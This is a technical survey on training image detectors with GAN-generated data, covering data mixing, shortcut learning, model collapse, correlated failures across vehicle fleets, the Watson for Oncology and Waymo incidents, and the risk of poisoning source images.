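Training usually proceeds in batches. A batch of 100 images would have contained five netted vehicles on average before the addition, and now only one would appear in every 20 batches. Getting every netted vehicle wrong would add only 0.05 percentage points to the model's error on the training set. If netting is as common in the field as in the real photographs, the same failure would add five percentage points to the error there, and far more against an enemy who nets every vehicle.

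If the developer instead draws half of each batch from the real photographs, the share with netting is half of 5%, or 2.5%, however many images the generator supplies. This works even if nobody has noticed that netting is missing. But one pass through the 50,000 generated images now uses each real photograph about 100 times, so the model may memorise the 25 netted vehicles instead of learning what netting looks like.

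*Training-Free Synthetic Data Generation with Dual IP-Adapter Guidance* (2025) describes a classifier trained in this way, with 16 real images per class and as many real as synthetic images in each batch. The training loss also contains a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{real}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{synthetic}}$$

In the netting example, setting $\lambda$ to 0.8 would give netted vehicles 4% of the total weight, close to their original 5%.

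### Shortcuts

Synthetic images can also teach a model something that real images would not. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that predicts the labels in its training images but has no real connection with them. A possible example comes from RarePlanes, a public collection of real satellite images of airfields and simulated ones made with a game engine. IQT, the American organisation behind it, warned that networks may focus on differences in shadows and grass textures instead of on the aircraft, but did not test which parts of the images its detectors used.

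The CycleGAN that IQT applied to the simulated images gave their neutral white light a warmer, sunlit look and tended to replace grass with arid ground. Replacing the grass changed the content of the scene as well as its realism. If simulated images supply most examples of an aircraft, and the CycleGAN puts most of them on arid ground, a detector could learn to associate that aircraft with deserts.

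Van Etten, in *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 1*, tested the filtered images on 14 Russian and Chinese aircraft types and a class for all others. He scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1, averaged over the classes. Adding simulated images to the real ones raised the score slightly, and filtering them first made no further difference. The filter helped only when the team also added rotated, shifted and recoloured copies of the rarest real aircraft. This combination scored 0.44 ± 0.02, compared with 0.39 ± 0.02 for the best detector trained only on real images. Van Etten calls the improvement modest, given that it took seven experiments to find.

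The detector improved most on the rarest aircraft, the MiG-29. Van Etten's *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2* reports that its F1 score for MiG-29s rose more than twentyfold, though the training set contained only six real ones. Since an F1 score cannot exceed 1, the earlier score must have been below 0.05, so the detector had hardly found any. The same detector scored 43% higher at airfields that appeared in its training images than at new ones. It may have partly learned the backgrounds, but the mix of aircraft may also have differed between airfields.

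The satellite experiment with six real examples per object gives stronger evidence of a shortcut. The confidence thresholds failed there because the detectors had learned what simulated objects look like.

Mixing real and generated images can itself create a shortcut. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, consider a set of real photographs in which most men smile and most women do not. A developer adds generated pictures of smiling women until the numbers balance. A network that can tell generated images from real ones may then learn that generated women smile and real women do not, and so continue to misjudge real women. They prove that adding synthetic images to such a skewed dataset can never remove the problem completely, because the real images remain as skewed as before and a network that recognises them can still exploit the skew.

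A detector trained on RarePlanes could have learned this shortcut, because most training images of the rarest aircraft were simulated and most images of common ones were real. A simulated look was therefore a clue that the aircraft was rare, but real images of the MiG-29 don't have that look. The large gain for the MiG-29 suggests that the detector also learned something about the aircraft itself.

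### Mixing, weighting and finishing on real images

Qraitem and colleagues avoid the shortcut by training on generated and real images separately. They train first on generated images, with equal numbers of every combination (smiling men, unsmiling men and so on), and then on real images only. Telling real images from generated ones therefore doesn't help the network at either stage. On a set of faces in which 95% of each class came from one group, this beat two methods that mix the images by more than 10% in accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy. The final stage can bring back the skew of the real data, so they also combined their approach with methods that correct for bias.

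The order in which a model trains on real and synthetic images matters. Felter, Sustaita and Starling (2024), in *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition*, trained tank detectors at West Point on 508 real aerial photographs, most of them apparently from the war in Ukraine, plus either 1,254 images from a game engine or 810 from Stable Diffusion. On 183 real test images, detectors trained on a mix of real and synthetic images had mean average precision scores of 0.700 with the game-engine images and 0.719 with the Stable Diffusion images. Training on synthetic images first and real ones last gave 0.695 and 0.716. Both methods improved the scores by roughly 10%. Finishing on synthetic images brought no significant improvement, as one would expect if the last stage pulls the model towards the images it contains.

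The differences between mixing and finishing on real images are too small to favour either method there. Finishing on real images should matter more when the source of an image reveals its label, as in the smiling example. But it is not a reliable fix. Van Etten trained the detector on real images of aircraft, then simulated ones, then real ones again, and it did slightly worse.

Simple mixing can work well when the synthetic images are good and some real ones remain. In the original *RarePlanes* (2020) experiments, models trained on 90% simulated and 10% real images identified aircraft nearly as well as models trained only on real images. The later results on rare types show that a good overall score can hide poor performance on those types.

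Weighting is most useful when generated images greatly outnumber real ones. Jain and colleagues minimise

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i^{\text{real}} + \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell_j^{\text{other}}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on each example and $\alpha$ is the total weight of the second source, however many examples it contains. They choose $\alpha$ by testing several values on real data kept out of training. In their experiments, the well-weighted mixture consistently matched or beat either source alone, whereas equal pooling could get worse as the second source grew. Their second sources were other real datasets, such as film reviews from a different website, so the method still needs testing on GAN images. A developer with eight real images per class would also have very few to spare for choosing the weight.

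All these methods depend on the real images to supply what the generator omits. If none of the 500 photographs shows netting, no batch will contain it, whatever the weights. The model's response to a netted vehicle then depends on how it generalises from uncovered vehicles, and only a test on real netted vehicles would show whether it does so correctly.

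## Repeated training on generated data

In a self-consuming loop, developers train a new generator on images from an older one, train another on the new generator's images, and so on. Each generator learns its predecessor's errors and adds its own. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. In the experiments described so far, a detector or classifier trains on a generator's images, but its output does not return to the generator, so it can pick up only that generator's errors. A detector trained once on GAN images therefore does not suffer from model collapse, however many images the developer uses.

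### Three kinds of loop

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained StyleGAN2 on generated images. The first generator trained on 70,000 photographs of faces. Each later one trained from scratch on 70,000 images from the generator before it, which they call the fully synthetic loop. A cross-hatched pattern in the images, possibly a by-product of the network's design, grew stronger with each generation. Over five generations, the FID rose, and precision and recall both fell.

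GAN training helps explain why the pattern grows. From the second generation on, the discriminator's "real" images are generated ones that already contain the cross-hatching. A generator that left it out would score worse, so each generator reproduces the pattern and may add to it.

In a second version, the team kept all 70,000 real photographs in every training set and added 70,000 images from each earlier generator. By the sixth generation, real photographs made up a sixth of the set. The scores worsened in the same way, though more slowly, and the cross-hatching was fainter.

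The third version adds new real images at every generation. Alemohammad and colleagues tested it with simple statistical models and a diffusion model for handwritten digits, not with a GAN. Quality settled at a level that depended on the mixture of real and generated data but not on how good the first generator was. A moderate amount of generated data improved quality because it passed on information from earlier real images that the newest generator would not otherwise have received. Too much generated data lowered quality when the sampling favoured typical images, and the tolerable ratio of generated to real data fell as the amount of real data grew. A developer who turned to a GAN because real images had run out is unlikely to have new ones for every generation.

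### Why the variance vanishes while its average stays the same

A one-dimensional example shows how variety can disappear even when nobody makes a mistake. Draw $n$ numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, estimate its mean and variance from them, draw $n$ new numbers from the estimated distribution, and repeat. If $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance after $t$ rounds, then

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \lambda\, y_t\, \sigma_t^2, \qquad y_t \sim \frac{\chi^2_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

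The random factor $y_t$ is the estimation error. It is sometimes above 1 and sometimes below, and its average is exactly 1. The number $\lambda$ measures sampling bias. At $\lambda = 1$ the draws are unbiased, and at lower values they stay closer to the mean, as when a developer keeps only typical samples. Since $y_t$ averages 1, the expected variance is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \lambda^t \sigma_0^2$$

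With $\lambda = 0.7$, it falls to $0.7^5 \approx 17\%$ of its original value after five rounds.

With $\lambda = 1$, the expected variance never changes, yet Alemohammad and colleagues prove that the variance tends to zero with probability 1. A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose that each round multiplies the variance by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the expected variance stays constant. But one rise and one fall together multiply the variance by $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, so after 20 rounds with ten of each, the variance is about 6% of its starting value. The average stays constant only because a few runs grow very large. About one run in a million rises 20 times in a row and ends at more than 3,000 times its starting variance.

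The same thing happens with the real factor, because the average of $\log y_t$ is below zero even though the average of $y_t$ is 1. The logarithms add up over the rounds, so almost every run drifts towards a variance of zero. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated 10,000 runs of a close variant with 100 samples per round. After 100 rounds, about 10% of the runs had lost at least 95% of their variance. After 500 rounds, more than 70% had, while the largest variance was more than 10,000 times the original. A developer runs the loop once, so the typical run matters more than the average.

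This decline is slow. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the probability of the standard deviation still exceeding $\epsilon$ after $k$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{\sigma_0}{\epsilon}\exp\left(-\frac{k}{4n-1}\right)$$

so collapse takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to $n$. In a typical unbiased run, the variance shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-t/n}$. Five rounds with 100 samples would cost about 5% of it, and five rounds with 70,000 samples would cost almost nothing. A set of faces is much more complicated than a bell curve, but it seems unlikely that chance alone spoiled StyleGAN2 in five generations. The GAN's own omissions and artefacts, compounded at each step, are a more plausible cause.

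Rare content is more likely to disappear by chance. Suresh and colleagues also studied categories, such as words in a text, and found that the time until one disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data. By their formula, a category with 25 examples would survive five rounds of pure resampling more than 99% of the time, and one with two examples would survive a little under half the time. These figures are for an ideal generator that copies the proportions in its training data. A generator that already tends to omit a category would lose it sooner.

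He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained chest X-ray generators for four generations, each on the previous one's output. The FID rose from 22.9 to 51.3, 78.8 and then 115.9. Common findings such as an enlarged heart kept a fairly stable share of the images, while consolidation and pneumonia declined markedly. The share of male patients rose from 53% to 70%. Every generation started from the same pretrained model, so the damage came from the data and not from repeatedly training one network.

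### Choosing the good-looking images

Developers usually select which generated images to use, either by discarding ugly ones by hand or by using truncation to favour typical ones. Alemohammad and colleagues repeated the fully synthetic loop with StyleGAN2's truncation set to 0.7. Precision rose over the generations instead of falling, but recall fell faster than it had without truncation, and the FID still got worse.

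Their digit generators showed the two kinds of failure more plainly. Digits generated without sampling bias became illegible by the tenth generation, while those generated with it stayed realistic but converged towards a single version of each digit. In the Gaussian example, each round shifts the estimated mean by a random amount with variance of about $\sigma_t^2/n$, so reducing the variance also limits the drift in the mean. The samples stay near the centre of the real data because they have lost variety. The 17% from the Gaussian formula does not apply to faces, though, because truncation of 0.7 is not the same as multiplying a variance by 0.7.

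A developer who cleans up each round by eye would therefore see the images hold their quality or even improve while their variety shrinks.

### Keeping the real images

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that the most alarming results come from discarding the old data. Developers can keep the real images when a new generator is ready. The paper compares replacing the data at each round with accumulating it by adding each new batch to the original data and all earlier batches.

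For linear models, where each model trains on labels that its predecessors produced, the difference has an exact form. Let $E$ be the expected test error of the first model. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of fresh error, so after $k$ rounds the error is $kE$. With accumulation, the newest batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data at round $i$. Its random error moves the model by $1/i$ as much, and the squared error grows by $1/i^2$ as much, which gives

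$$E\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{k^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E \approx 1.64\,E$$

The error never exceeds 1.64 times its starting value, no matter how many rounds follow. If the developer discards the real data and enlarges the synthetic set each round, the error still grows without limit, but only as fast as $\log k$.

The proof assumes that a linear model correctly describes the data and that its errors are random. A GAN that systematically omits rear views does not meet these assumptions. In the experiments, accumulation kept the error flat or falling for small language models, and roughly constant for a diffusion model of molecules. For variational autoencoders (an older type of image generator) trained on faces, the error kept rising slowly. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared. Gerstgrasser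 and colleagues tested no GANs. They also mention an earlier experiment, with a different architecture and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation. That experiment is closer to the situation of a developer with a few hundred radar images.

The StyleGAN2 loop with fixed real photographs was a case of accumulation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position* that the FID doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues call this collapse because the generator got worse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that accumulation avoided collapse because the error stopped growing. For someone who needs training images, a generator that has settled at twice the original FID is still worse. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigating the decline, so that it levels off, from preventing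 it, so that later generations are at least as good as the first. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can leave the final model worse than one trained on the real data alone.

Another response is to keep real data above a minimum share. Bertrand and colleagues proved in 2023 that this keeps the loop stable if the first generator is already good and each new one starts from its predecessor's parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no leading AI model that was trained from its predecessor's parameters. In the X-ray loop, He and colleagues tested training sets with 25%, 50% and 75% real data. The ages of the patients in the generated images drifted by 10.3 years with no real data, 10.5 with 25%, 8.6 with 50% and 7.6 with 75%. He and colleagues suggest that a loop may need at least 50% to 75% real data. A developer who uses a GAN to expand 500 real images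 into a set of 50,000 would have 1% real data.

More generated data is a weak substitute. Xu and colleagues show that in the Gaussian example, errors stay bounded without any further real data if the number of samples grows fast enough. Doubling it every round leaves the estimate of the mean with only twice the squared error of one made from the real data. But, as in a single training run, volume reduces only random error, and Xu and colleagues find that a biased estimator needs even faster growth. When He and colleagues let the synthetic set grow fivefold over the generations, the final FID was about 172, compared with 192 at constant size. (Both figures are well above the 115.9 in their main experiment, so comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons between them.)

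### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Much of the disagreement is about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, vanishing variance and the loss of rare data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, while *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1% real data improves the outcome. These results seem to conflict, but both may be right because the first is about whether additional data still helps and the second is about whether errors build up over generations.

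Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely for large models trained on web data, because real data stays available and datasets keep growing. They expect some rare data to disappear, but say it is unclear how much and how fast. Xie and Hu (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, they write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that recovery afterwards is nearly impossible. The claim about recovery is too strong if the real images still exist, since a developer can train a new generator on them. It also fits poorly with the finding that later generators, given fresh real data, reach the same quality regardless of what the first one was like.

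Small specialist datasets fall between the two positions. Their owners can easily keep every real image, which removes the worst case, but they lack the ever larger and better supply of data that the optimistic argument also relies on. The one loss that Schaeffer and colleagues still expect is that of rare cases, which may matter most for a detector of camouflaged vehicles or children in the road.

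### Verification and correction

A verifier is a person, program or second model that accepts or rejects each generated example before the next round of training. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reports experiments showing that training on a verified subset can work much better than training on unverified synthetic data, and in some settings better than training on the full set of human-written data. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* treats a verifier as a source of new external information, which explains how training with a verifier can succeed when a closed loop, which receives no such information, fails.

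The remedy therefore relies on the verifier having information that the generator lacks. Even a perfect verifier can only reject generated samples, so it cannot restore a rear view that the generator never produces. A verifier that favours typical images would also repeat the harm of sampling bias. To guard against this, the text version of He and colleagues' filter kept the three quarters of synthetic reports closest to real ones but favoured the real reports furthest from the average. In their image loop, filtering with 25% real data improved final quality by 40%, nearly matching the quality reached with 50% real data and no filter.

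Correction goes further and repairs bad examples. In *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (Gillman, Freeman and colleagues, 2024), a diffusion model generated human movements from text descriptions, and a physics simulator replaced each one with the closest movement it could physically reproduce. If a foot sank through the floor, the simulator was meant to lift it out. The team ran the loop for 50 generations, keeping the real data throughout. With 64 real examples and an equal number of generated ones, the uncorrected loop collapsed, while the corrected one stayed stable.

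Their theory describes an ideal corrector of strength $\gamma$, which turns the generator's distribution $p_\theta$ into

$$\frac{p_\theta + \gamma\, p_{\theta^*}}{1+\gamma}$$

where $p_{\theta^*}$ is the best distribution that this type of model could represent. A strong corrector roughly doubles the share of synthetic data for which they can guarantee stability. But anyone who could sample from $p_{\theta^*}$ would have no need of the loop. The guarantee also requires a first model close to the best one and a small enough synthetic share, although the experiments suggest that these two conditions can be relaxed.

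In practice, correction mainly kept the model from getting worse. After many generations, the corrected model was about as good as one that had continued training on only the real movements. Correction had another drawback in a simpler test on handwritten digits, where Gillman and colleagues replaced each generated digit with the nearest of 16 averages of real images of that digit. The digits stayed legible, but the synthetic part of the training set could contain at most 160 different images.

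Expert rules exist for bodies and floors because the physics is well understood. A radar simulator could be used to correct generated vehicles in a similar way, but its own errors would carry over into the corrected data. *PhysLoop* (2026), which describes a loop for generated video that also relies on a simulator, warns that such a loop is only as reliable as its detection and correction of errors. People can correct errors that no rule covers, but this can take a lot of work. Two physicians who edited hospital discharge summaries from He and colleagues' text loop had to rewrite 57% of the content in the first generation and about 88% by the third and fourth.

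### When a deployed model labels the next images

Although a detector doesn't generate images, the labels it produces can be used to train its successor. Suppose a fleet of cars or drones records new footage, the current detector draws the bounding boxes, and the developer trains the next detector on the result. This training data consists of real images whose labels contain the old detector's mistakes.

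He and colleagues tested something similar with a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. Each generation trained on the same 9,781 real images, paired with reports that the previous generation had written and no human had checked. Over four generations, the share of reports with "no acute findings" despite a critical condition rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Detection of critical findings fell from 80% to 8%, while invented findings stayed at about 20%. By the end, fewer than 1% of the reports were unique. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. In one analysis, detection of collapsed lungs falls from 82% to 30%, while in another the model reports a collapsed lung in 95% of images. The overall decline is clearer than the result for any single condition.

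Real images did not stop the decline, because the errors came in through the text. Detectors in cars or weapons could decline in a similar way, though this is an inference. If the old detector misses a pedestrian, that pedestrian has no box in the new detector's training data, so the new detector is trained to treat the spot as empty road. If each detector learned to find only 90% of the kinds of pedestrian that its predecessor could find, and nobody added new labels, the fifth successor would find $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the kinds the original found. Real detectors may do better, since a network can sometimes generalise past gaps in its labels.

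Developers can make this worse by keeping only the detector's most confident labels. That improves the average label but removes unusual views, much as truncation does for a GAN. Saving only the scenes in which the system detected something has a similar effect, because scenes with a missed object never reach the training set. If the system instead sends doubtful scenes to human annotators, their labels add information that didn't come from the detector, but this doesn't help with objects that the detector confidently misses.

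Developers can also train a generator on generated data by accident. Alemohammad and colleagues found images from StyleGAN and other generators in LAION-5B, a huge public collection used to train Stable Diffusion. A developer who gathers photographs of a rare vehicle from the web, as Fokkinga and colleagues did, could pick up generated ones and train the next generator on them. In medicine, He and colleagues recommend permanent tags on AI-generated records and a minimum share of verified human data in retraining. A perception team could similarly record which model produced each image and each label, so that it can go back to the human-labelled real images if a later generation turns out worse.

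## One flaw in many fielded copies, and the public record of failures

Once a developer has trained a detector, installing it in each additional vehicle costs almost nothing. Every copy has the same parameters, so if one copy misreads an image, any other copy that receives that image makes the same mistake. Copying makes failures happen together without raising their average number.

Suppose an army's drones meet a new kind of camouflage, and any one detector has a 5% chance of being blind to it. If 1,000 drones carry copies of one detector, there is a 5% chance that all of them are blind and a 95% chance that none is. If they carry 1,000 detectors with unrelated flaws, about 50 are blind nearly every time. The average is 50 either way. For $N$ drones and a chance $q$, the standard deviation of the number that fail is

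$$N\sqrt{q(1-q)} \;\text{ for copies}, \qquad \sqrt{Nq(1-q)} \;\text{ for unrelated detectors}$$

which comes to about 218 and 7 in this example.

If all the drones share one detector, an opponent who can try one camouflage after another would need about 20 attempts, on average, to find one that hides a vehicle from the whole fleet. With unrelated detectors, no single camouflage is likely to blind many more than 50 drones. Clustered errors matter less on public roads, where few people are looking for a fleet's blind spot. Clustering may even help there, because several cars making the same error on one day attract attention, and one correction can fix them all.

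Researchers call reliance on a single model "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting one variety of a crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can worsen a group's decisions even when the shared algorithm is the most accurate one available to each member. Their model concerns decision-makers who choose among the same alternatives, such as employers ranking applicants, so it does not transfer directly to cars that monitor different stretches of road. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the comparison with agriculture does not by itself show that monoculture is bad. For detectors, the case against it depends on whether simultaneous failures are worse than the same number of scattered ones.

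### A second detector trained on the same images

Engineers often install two detectors and have the vehicle react if either one finds an object. If each misses 1% of objects and their errors are independent, the pair misses $0.01 \times 0.01$, or 0.01%. If both learned from the same flawed images and miss the same objects, the pair misses 1%, the same as one detector alone.

Real pairs fall somewhere in between. Let $p$ be the share of objects that each detector misses, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Then

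$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p$ at 1%, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between errors | Share that both miss | Objects missed per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 199 |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 6,040 |
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the number of objects that both detectors miss. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured much higher values. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and small colour pictures. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for pictures. When each learned from its own half of the images, it fell to about 0.58 and 0.66. Giving the networks different designs or starting values made almost no difference.

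Shared training images therefore account for only a small part of the correlation in this experiment. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that claims about excessive agreement need a baseline, because many models get the hard questions wrong anyway. Most networks will misread a badly smudged letter, whatever they trained on. But the two halves came from one collection, so anything missing from it was missing from both. The experiment did not test the kind of systematic omission a generator produces. The networks also misread about 9% of the letters and 28% of the pictures, so the correlations may differ for detectors that miss only 1%.

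Gottschalk and colleagues found that the networks agreed most where they were most confident. On the images that both networks scored as easiest, their few errors coincided almost perfectly. A special training loss could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Feeding the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a rough stand-in for different sensors, helped more than the other methods but still left the errors far from independent.

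A camera and a radar should make a better pair than two cameras, since fog that blocks the camera's view may not affect the radar. Generated data could undo part of this benefit. If a developer trains one detector on colour photographs and another on infrared images generated from those photographs, a type of vehicle missing from the photographs will be missing from both training sets, even though the sensors work differently.

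Buying the second detector from another company may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models agree with each other more than with the correct answers, and that this tendency is stronger among models from the same company and among larger models. Image detectors may behave differently, but detectors that different companies train on a common source, such as Ukraine's battlefield platform, are likely to share its gaps.

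### When retraining helps

When two detectors fail on the same object, what a developer can do about it depends on the cause. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, separate errors that come from chance in training, such as random starting values, from errors that come from the training sample itself. If most training runs on a given sample would produce a model that classifies an image correctly, a developer can train several models on that sample, and the probability that all of them fail falls exponentially with the number of models.

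If the sample lacks the relevant examples, more runs do not help. Suppose 1% of real tank images show the rear. The chance that a set of $n$ independently collected images contains no rear view is

$$(1-0.01)^n$$

If each image has a 1% chance of showing the rear view, the chance that a training set contains no rear views is 37% for 100 images and 5% for 300. When the rear view is absent, every model trained on that set may fail on it, however many models there are. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold therefore warn that redundancy gives "false security" without independent data.

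If a generator never produces rear views, the 0.01 in the formula becomes zero, so the chance that a set of its images contains none is 100% for any $n$.

The same theory suggests a partial remedy. With a fixed amount of real data, two models trained on separate halves can be less likely to fail together than two copies of one model trained on everything. To get this benefit with a GAN, a developer would have to split the real images before training and build a separate generator from each half. If the developer instead divided one generator's images between two detectors, both detectors' training data would lack whatever that generator omitted. However, splitting 16 real photographs would leave only eight for each generator, and GANs already do badly with so few. Two GANs of the same design might also omit the same difficult things.

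### No known accident traced to a GAN

None of the studies and incident reports cited in this report describes an accident or a withdrawn system that anyone traced to GAN-generated training data. A systematic search of accident databases might still find one. The lack of such cases is weak evidence of safety.

Armed forces seldom publish the failures of their targeting systems or the contents of their training sets. There may also have been few targeting systems trained on synthetic data. In *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a primer from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Deng (2023) described military and security uses of synthetic data as mostly experimental.

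Civilian investigators can establish in an accident report that a car failed to brake for a pedestrian, but not whether the detector learned that error from a generated image, a real one or a wrong label. To find out, the developer would need records of which images came from which generator, and would then have to retrain the detector without the generated images and repeat the test.

The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that generated data has caused no accidents. If it had caused ten, and each had a 5% chance of a public investigation that identified the cause, the probability of finding no case on record would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The 5% is only an illustration, and the true chance could well be lower for weapons.

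### Watson for Oncology

The nearest medical case is Watson for Oncology, IBM software that recommended cancer treatments and was trained on invented patients instead of generated images. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) draws on slides that the product's deputy health chief at IBM presented in 2017. According to the slides, the poor recommendations were largely due to how IBM and doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre had trained the software. The doctors had made up the training cases, including 635 for lung cancer but only 106 for ovarian cancer. Just one or two doctors trained it for each type of cancer, so it learned their personal preferences as the correct answers.

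In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug that can cause fatal bleeding, for a man who already showed signs of severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering believed this recommendation came from a system test and never reached a real patient. The slides mentioned no harm to patients, and Fortune (2018) reported that there was none. IBM disputed the account as inaccurate and out of date.

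The cancer centre also defended the invented cases. It argued that standards of care change quickly, so a system trained on old patient records may learn outdated treatments, while doctors can write new cases that reflect current practice and cover more options. This is a reasonable argument for artificial data, provided someone checks that the cases resemble real patients.

Like a detector trained on GAN images, Watson learned from artificial data, and its small training set shaped the advice available at 230 hospitals. But people wrote its cases, so no generator could have omitted or altered anything. Nobody ran a controlled test of the slides' explanation by comparing the same software trained on real patients and on invented ones. A doctor also made the final decision about each treatment, whereas a driverless car acts on its own output.

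### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo's driverless cars show more clearly how one weakness can affect a whole fleet. In June 2026, the company recalled 3,871 automated driving systems because the software could drive a car into a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed, according to a notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that all the recalled vehicles had the fault.

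Waymo's failures came in clusters. Its cars drove into closed zones around Phoenix five times on 19 April, and seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, according to The Washington Times (2026). Cars on the same route meet the same roadworks, but if seven people had driven up to those cones, some of them would probably have noticed the closure.

Waymo began installing a correction on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to NHTSA's updated recall report (2026). Shared software let Waymo update the whole fleet quickly, but the correction did not eliminate the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

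On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company could show that they detect and respond to such situations safely. Waymo replied that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). It nevertheless also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. City-street service and freeway tests with a specialist in the car continued, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo had driven on California's highways for years before it offered public freeway rides (Paoletto, 2026), so long experience had not removed the weakness.

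No known source links these failures to generated training data. The recall report attributes them to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a decision error, which perfect training images might not have prevented. The stated cause also describes what the software did but not why, so even a detailed public recall leaves the role of the training data unknown.

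### Deliberate corruption of the source images

An attacker could also use a few images to affect a whole fleet. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, warn that growing reliance on AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy. An opponent might tamper with stored images or arrange for cameras to record something misleading.

An attacker has to tamper with fewer images when real training data is scarce. If an attacker corrupts five of a developer's 500 real photographs (1%), a generator that reproduces the proportions in its training data would put the corrupted feature into about 500 of 50,000 generated images. The attacker would have to alter 500 photographs to corrupt the same share of 50,000 real ones. The generated images would also show the feature from new angles and against new backgrounds, so a search for copies of the five original files would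 miss them.

The corruption may not survive, however. GAN training penalises a generator only slightly for omitting rare content, so the generator might drop a feature that appears in 1% of its training images. But it might also preserve patterns too faint for people to see, as CycleGAN did when it hid the details of aerial photographs in maps. A developer would have to test each generator to find out which happens.

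Deng accepts that attackers can poison synthetic data but considers it less prone to poisoning than real-world data, which often comes from distant or uncontrolled places. This is persuasive for simulated data, because a developer can build the 3D models and compute the images in a secure laboratory. The argument is less persuasive for a GAN, because its source images are real-world data, perhaps drone footage from a battlefield or photographs from the web. A small source set helps, because people can examine 500 photographs and check where each came from far more easily than they could with a million.

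Deng also warns that synthetic data can make familiar risks more pervasive, which can happen even if the risk of poisoning is lower. Suppose ten detectors each learn from a separate real dataset, and each dataset has an independent 10% chance of corruption. On average, one detector learns from corrupted data, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If a single generator with a 2% chance of corruption supplies all ten, the average falls to 0.2 detectors, but the chance that all ten learn from corrupted data rises to 2%.

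## Testing generated data and the models trained on it

A developer who wants to rely on generated images needs to know whether they resemble real ones, whether they cover the variety found in real ones, and whether a model trained on them works on real data. Each question needs its own tests, because a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

| Question | Tests | What a good result can still miss |
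|---|---|---|
| Do the images resemble real ones? | Precision; people sorting real images from generated ones | Missing views, wrong labels |
| Do they cover the real variety? | Recall; searching for near-duplicates; comparing how often each kind of object appears | Errors within an image, and anything absent from the real images too |
| Does a model trained on them work? | Training on generated images and testing on held-out real data, as in the classification accuracy score | Conditions absent from the test data |

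The FID combines realism and variety in one score and does not measure how useful images are for training. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) notes that it is still the most popular score. Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026) write in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* that developers usually pick the version of a generator with the best FID and take all their images from it.

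### FID against human judgement and trained models

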